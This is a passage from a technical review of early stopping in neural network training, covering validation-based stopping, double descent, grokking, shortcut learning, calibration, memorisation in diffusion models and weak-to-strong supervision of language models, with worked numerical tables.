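- The model is linear, and each step uses one randomly chosen example and the same, sufficiently small learning rate.
- The size of the noise is known.
- The variances of the inputs along successive directions fall faster than 1/j.
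- The true rule lies mainly along the wide directions, but not too strongly.
- The safety factor is above a threshold that rises with the learning rate, from 1 to at most 4/3.

The expected squared error in the weights is then within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee, provided the variances have no large gap at the relevant scale. The expected number of steps is at most a constant times the oracle time, when the error from missing signal equals the error from noise. Whoever trains the model need not know how concentrated the true rule is. If the variances fall like 1/j² and the exponent r for this concentration is 0.2, halving the noise makes the oracle time 2.7 times as long and lowers the error bound by a third.

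The safety factor is necessary because picking examples at random keeps the training error above the noise level. If the factor is too close to 1, training may stop much later or not at all. The constants also depend on how strongly single examples dominate a direction. A measure of this dominance exceeded 1,000 on two designs built from data, so the guarantee may be loose there unless the learning rate is very small. The rule also requires computing the error on the whole training set, although once per epoch can be enough.

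The main obstacle to using a discrepancy rule with most neural networks is that the noise level is unknown. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* (2025) shows that the ideal threshold is the average squared noise in the sample, and that using even the exact noise variance instead leaves an unavoidable error of order n^(−1/2) for n examples. With Gaussian noise, the two typically differ by 14% for 100 examples and by 1.4% for 10,000. Sonthalia and colleagues add that discrepancy rules usually aim to recover the underlying signal, which can require a different stopping time from predicting well on new inputs.

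### Oracle stopping and a real validation set

Most theoretical work on early stopping is about stopping at the true minimum of the test error, and so are several well-known experiments, including Caruana and colleagues' NETtalk comparison and Advani and Saxe's simulations. The benefits found in this work are therefore upper limits on what a practical rule can achieve with the same data.

Dodier's *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* shows how much the stopping point can vary when the validation set is small. He kept one training set of 20 cases, drew 1,000 validation sets of 20 cases each, and stopped training as soon as the validation error rose. Training stopped partway with 701 of the validation sets and never stopped early with 11. With the other 288, the error rose from the start, so the procedure returned the untrained network. Dodier found that the most likely stopping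 point is the best one whatever the size of the validation set, but the variation around it raises the expected error.

With a larger validation set, the chosen network is likely to be closer to the best one. If each checkpoint's validation error is within ε of its true error, the checkpoint with the lowest validation error has a true error at most 2ε above the best. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (2026) uses this argument for restoring images with an untrained network, where ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of held-out data. For the share of misclassified examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε of 6.4 percentage points with 95% probability for 100 checkpoints and 1,000 validation examples, and 0.64 points for 100,000 examples.

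These guarantees are pessimistic, because successive checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes on the same examples. Comparing many more checkpoints also loosens the guarantees only slightly. With 1,000 examples, going from 100 checkpoints to 10,000 raises ε from 6.4 to 8.0 points. An exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is to show that the guarantee for stopping with patience is never much worse than for choosing the best of a fixed number of epochs, and is sometimes much better.

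How much of early stopping's benefit remains in practice depends on how severe overtraining is. In the linear example with a wide and a narrow direction, complete training gives an error of 0.21 and oracle stopping gives 0.0225. Stopping three times too late, at t = 10, keeps 88% of that improvement, but stopping three times too early, at t = 1, keeps only 33%. Holding out a fifth of the data raises the lowest possible error to 0.026, which loses only 2% of the improvement. In Amari and colleagues' data-rich case, by contrast, holding out data increases the error by many times more than even oracle stopping could reduce it.

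### Validation data that differ from the data of use

Choosing the stopping point by validation error assumes that the validation examples resemble the cases on which people will use the network. Sarle says that good generalisation typically requires a large and representative sample, among other conditions, and warns that predictions far from the training cases are notoriously unreliable. A validation set from the wrong source won't reveal such failures, and it can also lead to the wrong stopping time. In least squares, the best stopping time depends on how much the new inputs vary along each direction, even if the training data stay the same.

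The damage done by an unrepresentative validation set varies. Suppose that new inputs in the linear example vary equally along both directions, but the validation inputs vary as little along the narrow direction as the training inputs do. The validation error is then lowest at t = 4.3 instead of 3.3, and stopping there gives an error in use only 6% above its minimum.

If the strong weight now lies along the narrow direction and the validation inputs don't vary along it, perhaps because they all come from one hospital, the validation error is lowest at t = 0.7, when the model has learned almost nothing about the strong weight. Stopping there gives an error in use of 0.94, which is more than four times the 0.21 after complete training. The error at the best stopping time is 0.18. The validation error wouldn't reveal that training had stopped too early.

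## When stopping early does not help

Even at the best possible point, stopping early helps only if further training would make predictions worse. A network may fit the noise in its training data without losing accuracy on new data, or its error there may rise for a while and then fall lower than before. A network may also learn a misleading pattern first, and stopping early then preserves the mistake.

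### Memorising random labels without harm

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 1,400 of which showed cars with random labels. They compared six kinds of convolutional network with roughly 1, 10 or 100 trainable weights per photograph, and averaged each result over about 30 random starts. The simplest kept its hidden weights fixed, and the deepest had 28 layers. Most of the networks trained for 1,500 epochs. They counted each network's mistakes on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs and, separately, how many of the cars' random labels it had not yet fitted.

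The fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower ones got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car label, and the error hardly rose afterwards. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová chose the best stopping point using the test photographs. This oracle stopping makes early stopping look better than it would in practice, but it still gained almost nothing for the larger, deeper networks.

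The result held under several changes to the training method. With cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images and a falling learning rate, the test error of five networks with about 2.7 million weights each stayed nearly constant for up to 2,000 epochs. Varying the number of photographs from 1,536 to 9,216, or the share of random labels from 10% to 80%, affected the test error a lot but did not make it rise substantially late in training.

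The evidence is weaker when the random labels belong to extra cats and dogs instead of cars. The deeper networks still did best after memorising, but some of those trained with squared error then got visibly worse. All these experiments use one small task, but the hypothesis Boncoraglio and Zdeborová draw from them covers image classification in general.

Benign overfitting is when a model fits every training label, including the noisy ones, yet predicts well on new data. Early stopping may still help in this case, because the model may have predicted even better earlier in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore looked for a case where training to the end is provably best.

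### A kernel model that should not stop early

In their model, inputs have many coordinates, and each label is the sign of a linear function of the input with probability 1 − ε and a coin flip otherwise. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts by adding up a new input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. The similarity of two inputs is a smooth function of their inner product, which is scaled so that an input's inner product with itself is 1.

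Two random inputs with many coordinates are almost at right angles, so their scaled inner product is close to zero. A smooth function is almost a straight line near zero, so the kernel behaves like a linear model between different inputs. An example's similarity to itself is larger than the straight line predicts, and this excess lets the model memorise a random label by changing its output at one training example while barely affecting other inputs.

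Let b be the size of this excess divided by the slope of the linear part. After complete training, the model has learned a fraction s/(s + b) of what the examples suggest along a direction with eigenvalue s, the same fraction that ridge regression learns with a penalty of b. The kernel model thus fits every training label and still predicts new inputs as a regularised linear model would.

The best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels, which here is

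b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio of noise variance to signal variance is 1.45 when a fifth of the labels are random and 5.3 when half are. It is 0.57 even without random labels, because no linear function reproduces a sign exactly. The table gives the errors calculated from the formulas when a fifth of the labels are random and there are twice as many examples as input coordinates.

| Kernel | Error after fitting every label | Effect of stopping early |
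| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 0.1, strong linear part | 26.8% | Lowers the error |
| b = 1.45, critical | 24.8% | Raises the error |
| b = 10, strong capacity to memorise | 25.7% | Raises the error |

When b is below b*, the built-in penalty is too weak, and stopping early partly makes up for it. When b is above b*, the penalty is already too strong, so the error falls until the end of training but never reaches the best possible value. At b = b*, complete training gives a lower error than any other kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time.

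For a given kernel, only the share of random labels determines whether early stopping helps, though the number of examples and the size of the starting weights affect how much it helps. A kernel with b = 1.9 benefits only when more than 26% of the labels are random, and the gains Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for it are a few tenths of a percentage point.

The boundary stays the same when the inputs vary more along some directions than others, as long as the rule does not depend more on some of those directions than on others. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová exclude rules that depend mainly on the directions along which the inputs vary most. Early stopping can beat ridge regression by a growing margin on those problems, so the boundary could move there.

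The kernel is also fixed, whereas a network's hidden units change during training. The theory shows that memorising need not hurt generalisation, but it does not explain why larger and deeper networks end up with a suitable balance between the shared rule and the capacity to memorise.

### Why theories of shallow networks disagree

Han and colleagues and Montanari and Urbani both found that networks with one hidden layer eventually predict worse when they fit noisy labels. These results do not directly contradict Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's, because their own two-layer network also got worse. Depth may therefore explain why the findings differ, but several other differences could matter too.

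- **Size.** Montanari and Urbani's example has about three weights per training example. The contrast in the cats-and-dogs experiment is clearest at 10 and 100 weights per photograph. In linear models, too, overtraining is worst when the numbers of weights and examples are equal.
- **Test inputs.** Han and colleagues' test inputs reuse the random halves of training examples, so whatever the network memorised about them affects its predictions. New photographs of cats and dogs probably share little with the memorised cars. The weaker result with randomly labelled cats and dogs is consistent with this.
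- **The measure of error.** Montanari and Urbani measure squared error, which rises when the student forgets the nonlinear part of the rule. A classifier can lose some of that part and still choose the right class.
- **Training time.** In Montanari and Urbani's theory, overfitting starts later in wider networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's squared-error networks had classified every car as its random label required, but their training loss was still above zero and slowly falling after 1,500 epochs. Some of the harm might come later.

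No experiment has yet separated these explanations by changing them one at a time.

### When the error falls twice

In epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single training run. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs. The smallest networks kept improving throughout. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, had a U-shaped test error curve and did best when stopped early. In the largest networks, the test error rose at about the time they fitted the training set and then fell again.

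Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This number grows with training time. A large network might be able to fit 10,000 examples after a few epochs and far more than 50,000 after a thousand. They propose that the test error peaks when the effective complexity passes the actual number of training examples. Just past that point, the network can barely fit the labels, and fitting them distorts the rest of its function. With more training, it can fit the wrong labels with less distortion.

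If this is right, early stopping helps mainly in networks that can only just fit their data. In some runs, such as those with 10% wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum. A patience rule would have stopped at the first minimum unless its patience was hundreds of epochs or more.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain the second fall differently. Each part of a model has its own U-shaped error curve, and the sum of these curves can have two dips if the parts learn at different speeds. In their linear example, two features contribute equally to the labels. One has a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1.5, and the other has a variance of 0.0225 and a true weight of 10. The table shows how the errors change in continuous time, assuming that the noise variance divided by the number of examples is 2.

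| Time | Error from the fast feature | Error from the slow feature | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 3.82 |
| 33 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| Convergence | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total error rises after t = 0.8 because the model fits noise along the fast feature before it has learned much about the slow one. The error then falls again, reaching its lowest value at about 40 times that training time, before rising once more. Stopping at either dip gives a lower error than training to the end, but the error is slightly lower at the second dip.

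Heckel and Yilmaz also remove the first dip by giving the slow feature a larger step size. When both features learn equally fast, both error curves reach their minimum together, and the lowest total error falls from 3.06 to 2.12. Adjusting step sizes also worked in real networks. In a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the last layer learned faster than the others, and giving it a smaller step size eliminated the double descent and lowered the error at the best stopping point. In an 18-layer residual network, slowing the later half of the layers also removed the second fall in error.

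This is good evidence that differences in learning speed can cause double descent, although Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem for networks gives only an upper bound on the error and applies only to extremely wide ones. Their example has far fewer weights than training examples, so the error can fall a second time even if the model cannot fit every label. In later theoretical work, *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) traces the second fall to features learned at different scales in a linear teacher-student model. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) studies how the amounts of data and noise combine to produce double descent. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) finds a possible cause that one-layer models lack.

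The second fall in test loss remains hard to predict. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three fitted the correct labels first. In the largest network, with seven layers, the test loss rose from about epoch 100 and started to fall again at about epoch 7,000. In the five-layer network, it never rose. In the three-layer network, it rose and did not recover within a million epochs, although this network fitted the training labels as well as the others did.

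Kubo and colleagues also compared the activity of hidden units for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The difference grew as training went on, especially near the output. This separation would let a network memorise wrong labels without changing how it treats ordinary images. But it was about as large in the five-layer network, which showed no double descent, so it does not explain the second fall in test error on its own.

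Label noise seems to be important to the second fall in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no second fall during training in any setting without added label noise. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found that it disappeared from their example when they removed the wrong labels. In the noisy version, a new linear classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer predicted the correct labels better than the network's own output layer did. The hidden layer also became less useful for separating the classes while test accuracy was falling. Chou and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to the unusual training conditions, so a later recovery does not necessarily mean the network has learned better features.

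### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting well on new data. In a standard example, a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trains on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answers these almost perfectly, while its accuracy on the rest stays close to chance, which is under 1%. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises steeply.

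A rule that ends training when the training error reaches zero, or when the validation accuracy has been flat for a while, can stop before this happens. The labels contain no noise, so early stopping can't help by keeping the network from fitting it.

Chou and colleagues tracked progress during the delay by measuring the smallest number of random dimensions onto which the network's hidden activity can be projected while keeping an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. This number fell gradually throughout training. For new examples, 5% to 50% of the total fall happened before test accuracy started to rise, depending on the task and network. The hidden layers were therefore improving all along, while the output layer was adapting mainly to the training examples. The network was changing even though the error curve was flat, as also happens on the plateau before hidden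 units specialise.

Grokking can occur without any improvement in the hidden layers. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduced a similar delay in their kernel model, whose features never change. Large random starting coefficients obscured the rule in the model's predictions until long after the model had fitted the random labels.

The practical importance of grokking is uncertain. Chou and colleagues say that its clean, extreme forms do not typically arise in real-world training, and that researchers produce them with small training sets, reduced weight penalties or unusually large starting weights. One published example with handwritten digits used only 1,000 of 60,000 training images and starting weights more than four times their usual size. The network ended at about 80% accuracy on a task where a simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With standard training, the delay disappeared. However, Kubo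 and colleagues cite reports of grokking in image classifiers and during the pre-training of language models. A network can thus be learning something useful during a long flat stretch, but not every network should be expected to improve late.

### Shortcuts

A network can also learn quickly from a feature that predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and in 95% of the training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The background is easy to detect, so its feature is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The animal's shape always matches the label but is harder to detect, so its feature is 0.3 for a cow and −0.3 for a camel. A linear model is trained by gradient descent to output 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with both weights starting at zero.

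| Time | Output for a cow on grass | Output for a cow on sand | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.49 | 0.257 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.92 | −0.64 | 0.140 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.94 | −0.29 | 0.087 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 100% |

Until about t = 36, the model classifies every animal by its background. Its accuracy would be 95% from the first evaluation, so a patience rule based on accuracy would stop training long before t = 36. If the model were then tested on cows that appear on sand as often as on grass, it would be right only half the time. A validation set in which 95% of animals also appear on their usual background would not reveal this problem.

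Longer training helps here only because some photographs contradict the shortcut. If every cow in the training set stood on grass, the model would settle on an output of −0.83 for a cow on sand, no matter how long it trained. Chan and colleagues' language models likewise never stopped using their shortcuts for comparing countries when the training text contained too few worked comparisons.

### Too much early alignment

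A network can also learn something slightly wrong by following the average of the training examples in a class too closely, because that average contains noise. When a network starts with very small weights, its hidden units first turn towards these averages while the loss barely falls. The weights grow and the loss drops substantially only after that.

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) call this over-alignment in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. They studied it by varying how strongly the hidden features change during training. In the image experiments, they multiplied the network's output by a constant c and adjusted the learning rate to match. A smaller c gives stronger feature learning. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the training images, but those with very weak or very strong feature learning did worse on new images.

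In one CIFAR-100 comparison, the best accuracy was 59.76% at c = 1/16, against 53.57% at the usual setting of c = 1, which gave too little feature learning. Over-alignment appeared at values of c below 1/16, so this difference does not measure its cost.

Yeom and colleagues explain the result using a network with one hidden layer and two clouds of random points. Very small starting weights keep the network close to the average of the training points, while larger ones let it move towards directions that fit individual points. The error from staying close to the average is easy to estimate. With 100 input coordinates, 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, the training average points about 26 degrees away from the true direction. A classifier that follows it misclassifies 3.7% of points, compared with 2.3% for the best possible classifier.

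Stopping early does not solve this problem. Yeom and colleagues' analysis and simulations suggest that the direction set in the early phase hardly changes while the loss falls. A network stopped at any point in that period therefore has much the same fault, and the remedy is to change the starting weights or the output scale. The best output multiplier shrinks as the network widens or the training set grows, so stronger feature learning works better for larger networks and datasets.

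The theorem only bounds the error from above, and it assumes that the training examples separate unusually cleanly into two classes, so the image experiments are better evidence that too much feature learning hurts. They also suggest that small starting weights, which make a network learn strong components before weak ones, can make this order too sharp.

### When loss rises but accuracy does not

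As with logistic regression, a network's test loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same, because the network grows more confident in its mistakes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. For example, a two-way classifier's test loss can rise even if it gets 75% of new examples right throughout training.

| Stage | Probability given to the chosen class | Accuracy | Test loss |
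| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.80 | 75% | 0.57 |
| Late | 0.99 | 75% | 1.16 |
| Late, after rescaling | 0.75 | 75% | 0.56 |

The loss doubles although the classifier makes the same choices. Dividing its log-odds by a constant, here about 4.2, restores sensible probabilities and brings the loss back down. This adjustment, called temperature scaling, requires fitting only that constant on held-out data.

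*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) describes a network that overfitted badly as measured by validation loss but only slightly as measured by validation accuracy. The validation loss was lowest at about epochs 4 to 6 and later rose to 1.13. Between epochs 6 and 9, the training loss fell by more than 60%, while validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%.

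In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error comes from probabilities that are too high or too low. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities, and it reflects how well the classifier separates the classes. The two errors reach their minimums at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimises neither. Berta and colleagues rescale the probabilities after each epoch, stop where the rescaled validation loss is lowest, and then correct the calibration of the chosen network. This gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data.

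Choosing the stopping point by calibration alone can reduce accuracy. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), stopping a 50-layer network at its lowest calibration error gave better-calibrated probabilities on new images but significantly more wrong answers.

Whether late training does harm can therefore depend on how people use the model. If they use its probabilities without correcting them, a rising test loss is a good reason to stop. If they need only its predicted classes, or can rescale the probabilities afterwards, the best stopping point may come later. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's conclusion is about classification errors. In their cross-entropy runs, the networks grew more confident long after they had fitted every random label, so the loss on new photographs could have risen while the number of errors stayed constant.

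Accuracy is not always better to monitor, either. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared validation measures on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they trained for all the planned epochs and picked a checkpoint afterwards, choosing by the measure they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as choosing by a loss. With a patience rule, the same choice could leave a larger gap to the best checkpoint. Flat stretches like the one in the cow example can cause this, because accuracy stays the same while the loss keeps falling.

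## Early stopping in diffusion and language models

Early stopping has a clearer purpose in image generators than in classifiers. A large classifier can memorise wrong labels and still classify new photographs well, so stopping its training early may gain little, but an image generator that memorises its whole training set is useless because it produces only copies. In language models, early stopping can limit a different kind of harm, caused by errors or bad examples in the training data. This harm can begin before the model has seen any example twice.

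### Why a generator that fits its data perfectly copies them

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to images, in amounts from faint to overwhelming, and adjusts a network to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

For a finite training set, one can write down the denoiser with the lowest training error. Given a noisy image x at noise level σ, it returns a weighted average of the training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

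exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²))

Suppose x is at distance 0.3 from one training image and 0.5 from another. At σ = 1 the two images get almost equal weights. At σ = 0.1 the nearer image gets about 3,000 times the weight of the other, so the denoiser returns it almost exactly. As generation removes the last of the noise, every sample ends up at a training image.

### When good images appear and when copying starts

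Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long training takes to reach this point. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in image generators, on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. The main network had 4 million weights. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and computed the FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

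The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. The table is calculated from these two numbers.

| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

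With fewer than about 330 training images, the network starts copying them before it generates good images, so no stopping time gives good images without copying. With more images, there is a window of good stopping times that widens as the training set grows. Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to generate good images and the time it took to start copying, so the minimum of about 330 images hardly changed between 1 and 16 million weights.

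At a low noise level, the error on 2,048 held-out images rose above the training error somewhat before the share of copies began to grow. An ordinary validation set would therefore have been enough to stop training in time.

Bonnaire and colleagues also ran experiments in which every step used the whole training set, so that after the same number of steps all networks had seen each of their images equally often. Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size. The delay therefore can't be explained only by how often images are repeated, although with batches of 512 images, a network training on 32,768 images does see each one half as often per step as a network training on 16,384.

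### Why more images delay copying

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) explains the delay with a kernel method, in which the model learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. The features common to all faces lie along directions whose eigenvalues hardly depend on the number of training images, P. To copy one image, the model must learn a feature confined to that image's immediate surroundings, which contain only 1/P of the training data. At noise level σ, such a feature has an eigenvalue proportional to σ^ν/P, where ν depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Learning it takes a time of at least order P/σ^ν, so doubling the number of images doubles the time needed to copy them.

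By the same reasoning, an image that occurs 100 times in the training set makes up 100/P of the data, and the model would memorise it about 100 times sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues note that image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images, although their training sets are very large. Duplicates in the training data could be one reason for this.

The formula gives a lower bound for models with fixed features. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer, Favero and colleagues found the same dependence on P even when the hidden units changed substantially.

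They also trained much larger U-Nets, with about half a billion weights, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. As before, copying began after a time roughly proportional to the number of images. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest training set and all of it for the smaller ones. When training on 16,384 images stopped as the validation error separated from the training error, the network produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4, about its lowest. It had roughly 30,000 weights for every training image, so lack of capacity cannot explain the absence of copies.

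In a further experiment, two networks learned from separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Until they began copying their training images, the networks produced nearly identical images. After that, each network's images drifted towards its own training set. The early similarity is better evidence than a low FID that the networks had learned something about faces in general.

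### What early stopping costs when data are scarce

It is easier to check whether generated text follows an artificial grammar than whether a generated photograph is valid. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings that such a grammar generates through several levels of random rules. Learning every rule takes about vm^(L+1) examples, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to expand each one, and L is the number of levels. For v = 16, m = 4 and L = 3, that is about 4,096 examples.

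When trained on 16,384 strings, the model produced valid new strings well before it began to copy. With only 256, its output became valid only once it consisted of copies. On a deeper grammar that required about 10,000 examples, a model trained on 1,024 learned the lowest levels of rules but never the deepest. Stopping that model early gives strings that are correct in each short stretch but wrong as a whole. Early stopping prevents the copying, but the model can learn the missing rules only from more data.

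### Why overfitting a diffusion model is harmful

Fitting the training data perfectly can be harmless in regression and classification. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not true of diffusion models. When the training images happen not to vary along some direction, linear regression never changes the weight for that direction. A diffusion model still gets a training signal there, because training adds noise in every direction. To reach the lowest training error, the model must treat all variation along that direction as noise and remove it, even though new images do vary there.

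For example, suppose that new images with added noise have a variance of 1 along this direction, of which 0.01 is noise. The model's correction should have a strength of 1, but the strength that minimises the training error is 1/0.01 = 100. By Farghly and colleagues' formula for a very wide linear network, the strength at training time τ is 100 × (1 − exp(−0.0002τ)).

| Training time τ | Strength of the correction | Squared error along this direction |
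| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 73 |
| 5,000 | 63 | 3,870 |
| Convergence | 100 | 9,801 |

The correction reaches the correct value at about τ = 50, then grows to a hundred times that value. At a lower noise level it ends up even larger, so the damage is worst in the last steps of generating an image.

Farghly and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any network. The training error and the error on new data can both be small only if the number of examples n is at least (8σ√d)^(−d′/2), where σ is the lowest noise level, d the number of pixel values and d′ the number of dimensions that the images actually occupy. If 8σ√d were 0.1 and d′ were 35, for example, n would have to be at least 3 × 10¹⁷. But the bound is informative only when the noise is very faint. For CIFAR-10 images and the lowest noise level in common use, a σ of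 about 0.0045, 8σ√d is about 2 and the bound is less than one example. For practical image generators, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

In those experiments, Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets of increasing width on part of CIFAR-10. When the networks were trained to convergence, the error on new images first fell with width and then rose, as the networks went from generating poor images to good ones to exact copies of training images. With early stopping, the error did not grow with width. Caruana and colleagues had reported much the same for small classifiers. Unlike many later image classifiers, though, these diffusion models did not do well at large sizes without early stopping. Training one network for all noise levels also reduced overfitting.

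### Finding the stopping point for an image generator

The FID is a poor guide to when to stop. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. The FID was almost the same whether they compared the generated images with the training images or with test images, even after the networks began copying training images, so a low FID doesn't rule out copying. In a typical run the FID also fell, rose and fell again. They could not find out why, and the second dip did not appear in their similar experiments on ImageNet. A patience rule based on the FID might stop at the first dip or wait for the second, by which time the network may be copying.

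The validation error detects copying but is a poor measure of how good the images look. One could also measure when copying begins on a small part of the data and scale that time up to the full dataset. At Bonnaire and colleagues' rate, a million images would allow 300 million steps before copying begins, but the rate depends on the network and the optimiser. Adam reaches both times in far fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

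Findings also conflict on whether to measure stopping time in training steps or in passes through the data. Marion and Wu found that copying began in proportionally fewer steps with larger batches, which suggests counting passes. Favero and colleagues found that copying began after about the same number of steps with small batches as with the whole training set, which suggests counting steps. Until someone explains the difference, a stopping time measured with one batch size may not hold for another.

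Marion and Wu think that most large image generators never get near the point where they would start copying training images, because reaching it would take more training than any reasonable budget allows. In their view, this largely explains why such models don't copy, and the open question is what they learn before that point. The linear law supports their explanation for a typical image, but a frequently duplicated one may be an exception.

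### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Language models increasingly do work that people cannot easily check, so the people who train them may give them wrong labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on the small model's labels, then tested the larger model against the true answers.

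They report how much of the gap between the two models the training recovers. If the supervisor gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% after training on true labels, a strong model that gets 70% after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. Strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half the gap, but they recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

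When the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then began to fall long before the end of the first pass through the data. This was probably because it first applied what it already knew about the task and then learned to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task, and 15 points more on the language tasks.

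Burns and colleagues used the true labels to find the best moment to stop. They call this "cheating" because nobody has those labels in the situation they want to understand. On the language tasks, using the supervisor's labels instead lost about 10 of the 15 points. A validation set with the same mistakes as the training set is a poor guide to when a model starts to copy them.

Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even without early stopping, so capacity alone doesn't determine how much a model imitates. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues had more success than with early stopping when they added a loss term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% and left much less to gain from ideal stopping.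 *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports similar overfitting to wrong labels in mathematics and reduces it by improving both the labels and the questions. Discarding wrongly labelled questions can leave too few good hard ones.

### The window before the supervisor's mistakes

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) explains why such a stopping time can exist. In its setup, the weak supervisor and the strong model both have fixed random hidden units and train only their output weights. The supervisor learns the true rule as well as its limited width allows. The strong model is infinitely wide and learns only from the supervisor's outputs.

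Suppose the true rule has a squared size of 1 and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is the best approximation to the rule that a network of its width can make, its output is 0.9 of the true rule plus unrelated mistakes with a squared size of 0.09. The missing tenth of the rule adds 0.1² = 0.01, which brings the total error to 0.1. The strong model cannot recover the missing tenth, because the labels don't contain it, but it can avoid the mistakes if training stops before it learns them.

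The strong model can learn the rule before it learns the supervisor's mistakes because the mistakes lie mostly along directions at the edge of the supervisor's capacity, where the strong model learns slowly. In this simplified example, it learns the rule at a rate of 1 and the mistakes at a rate of 0.01.

| Time | Error from the rule | Error from copied mistakes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
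| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| Convergence | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

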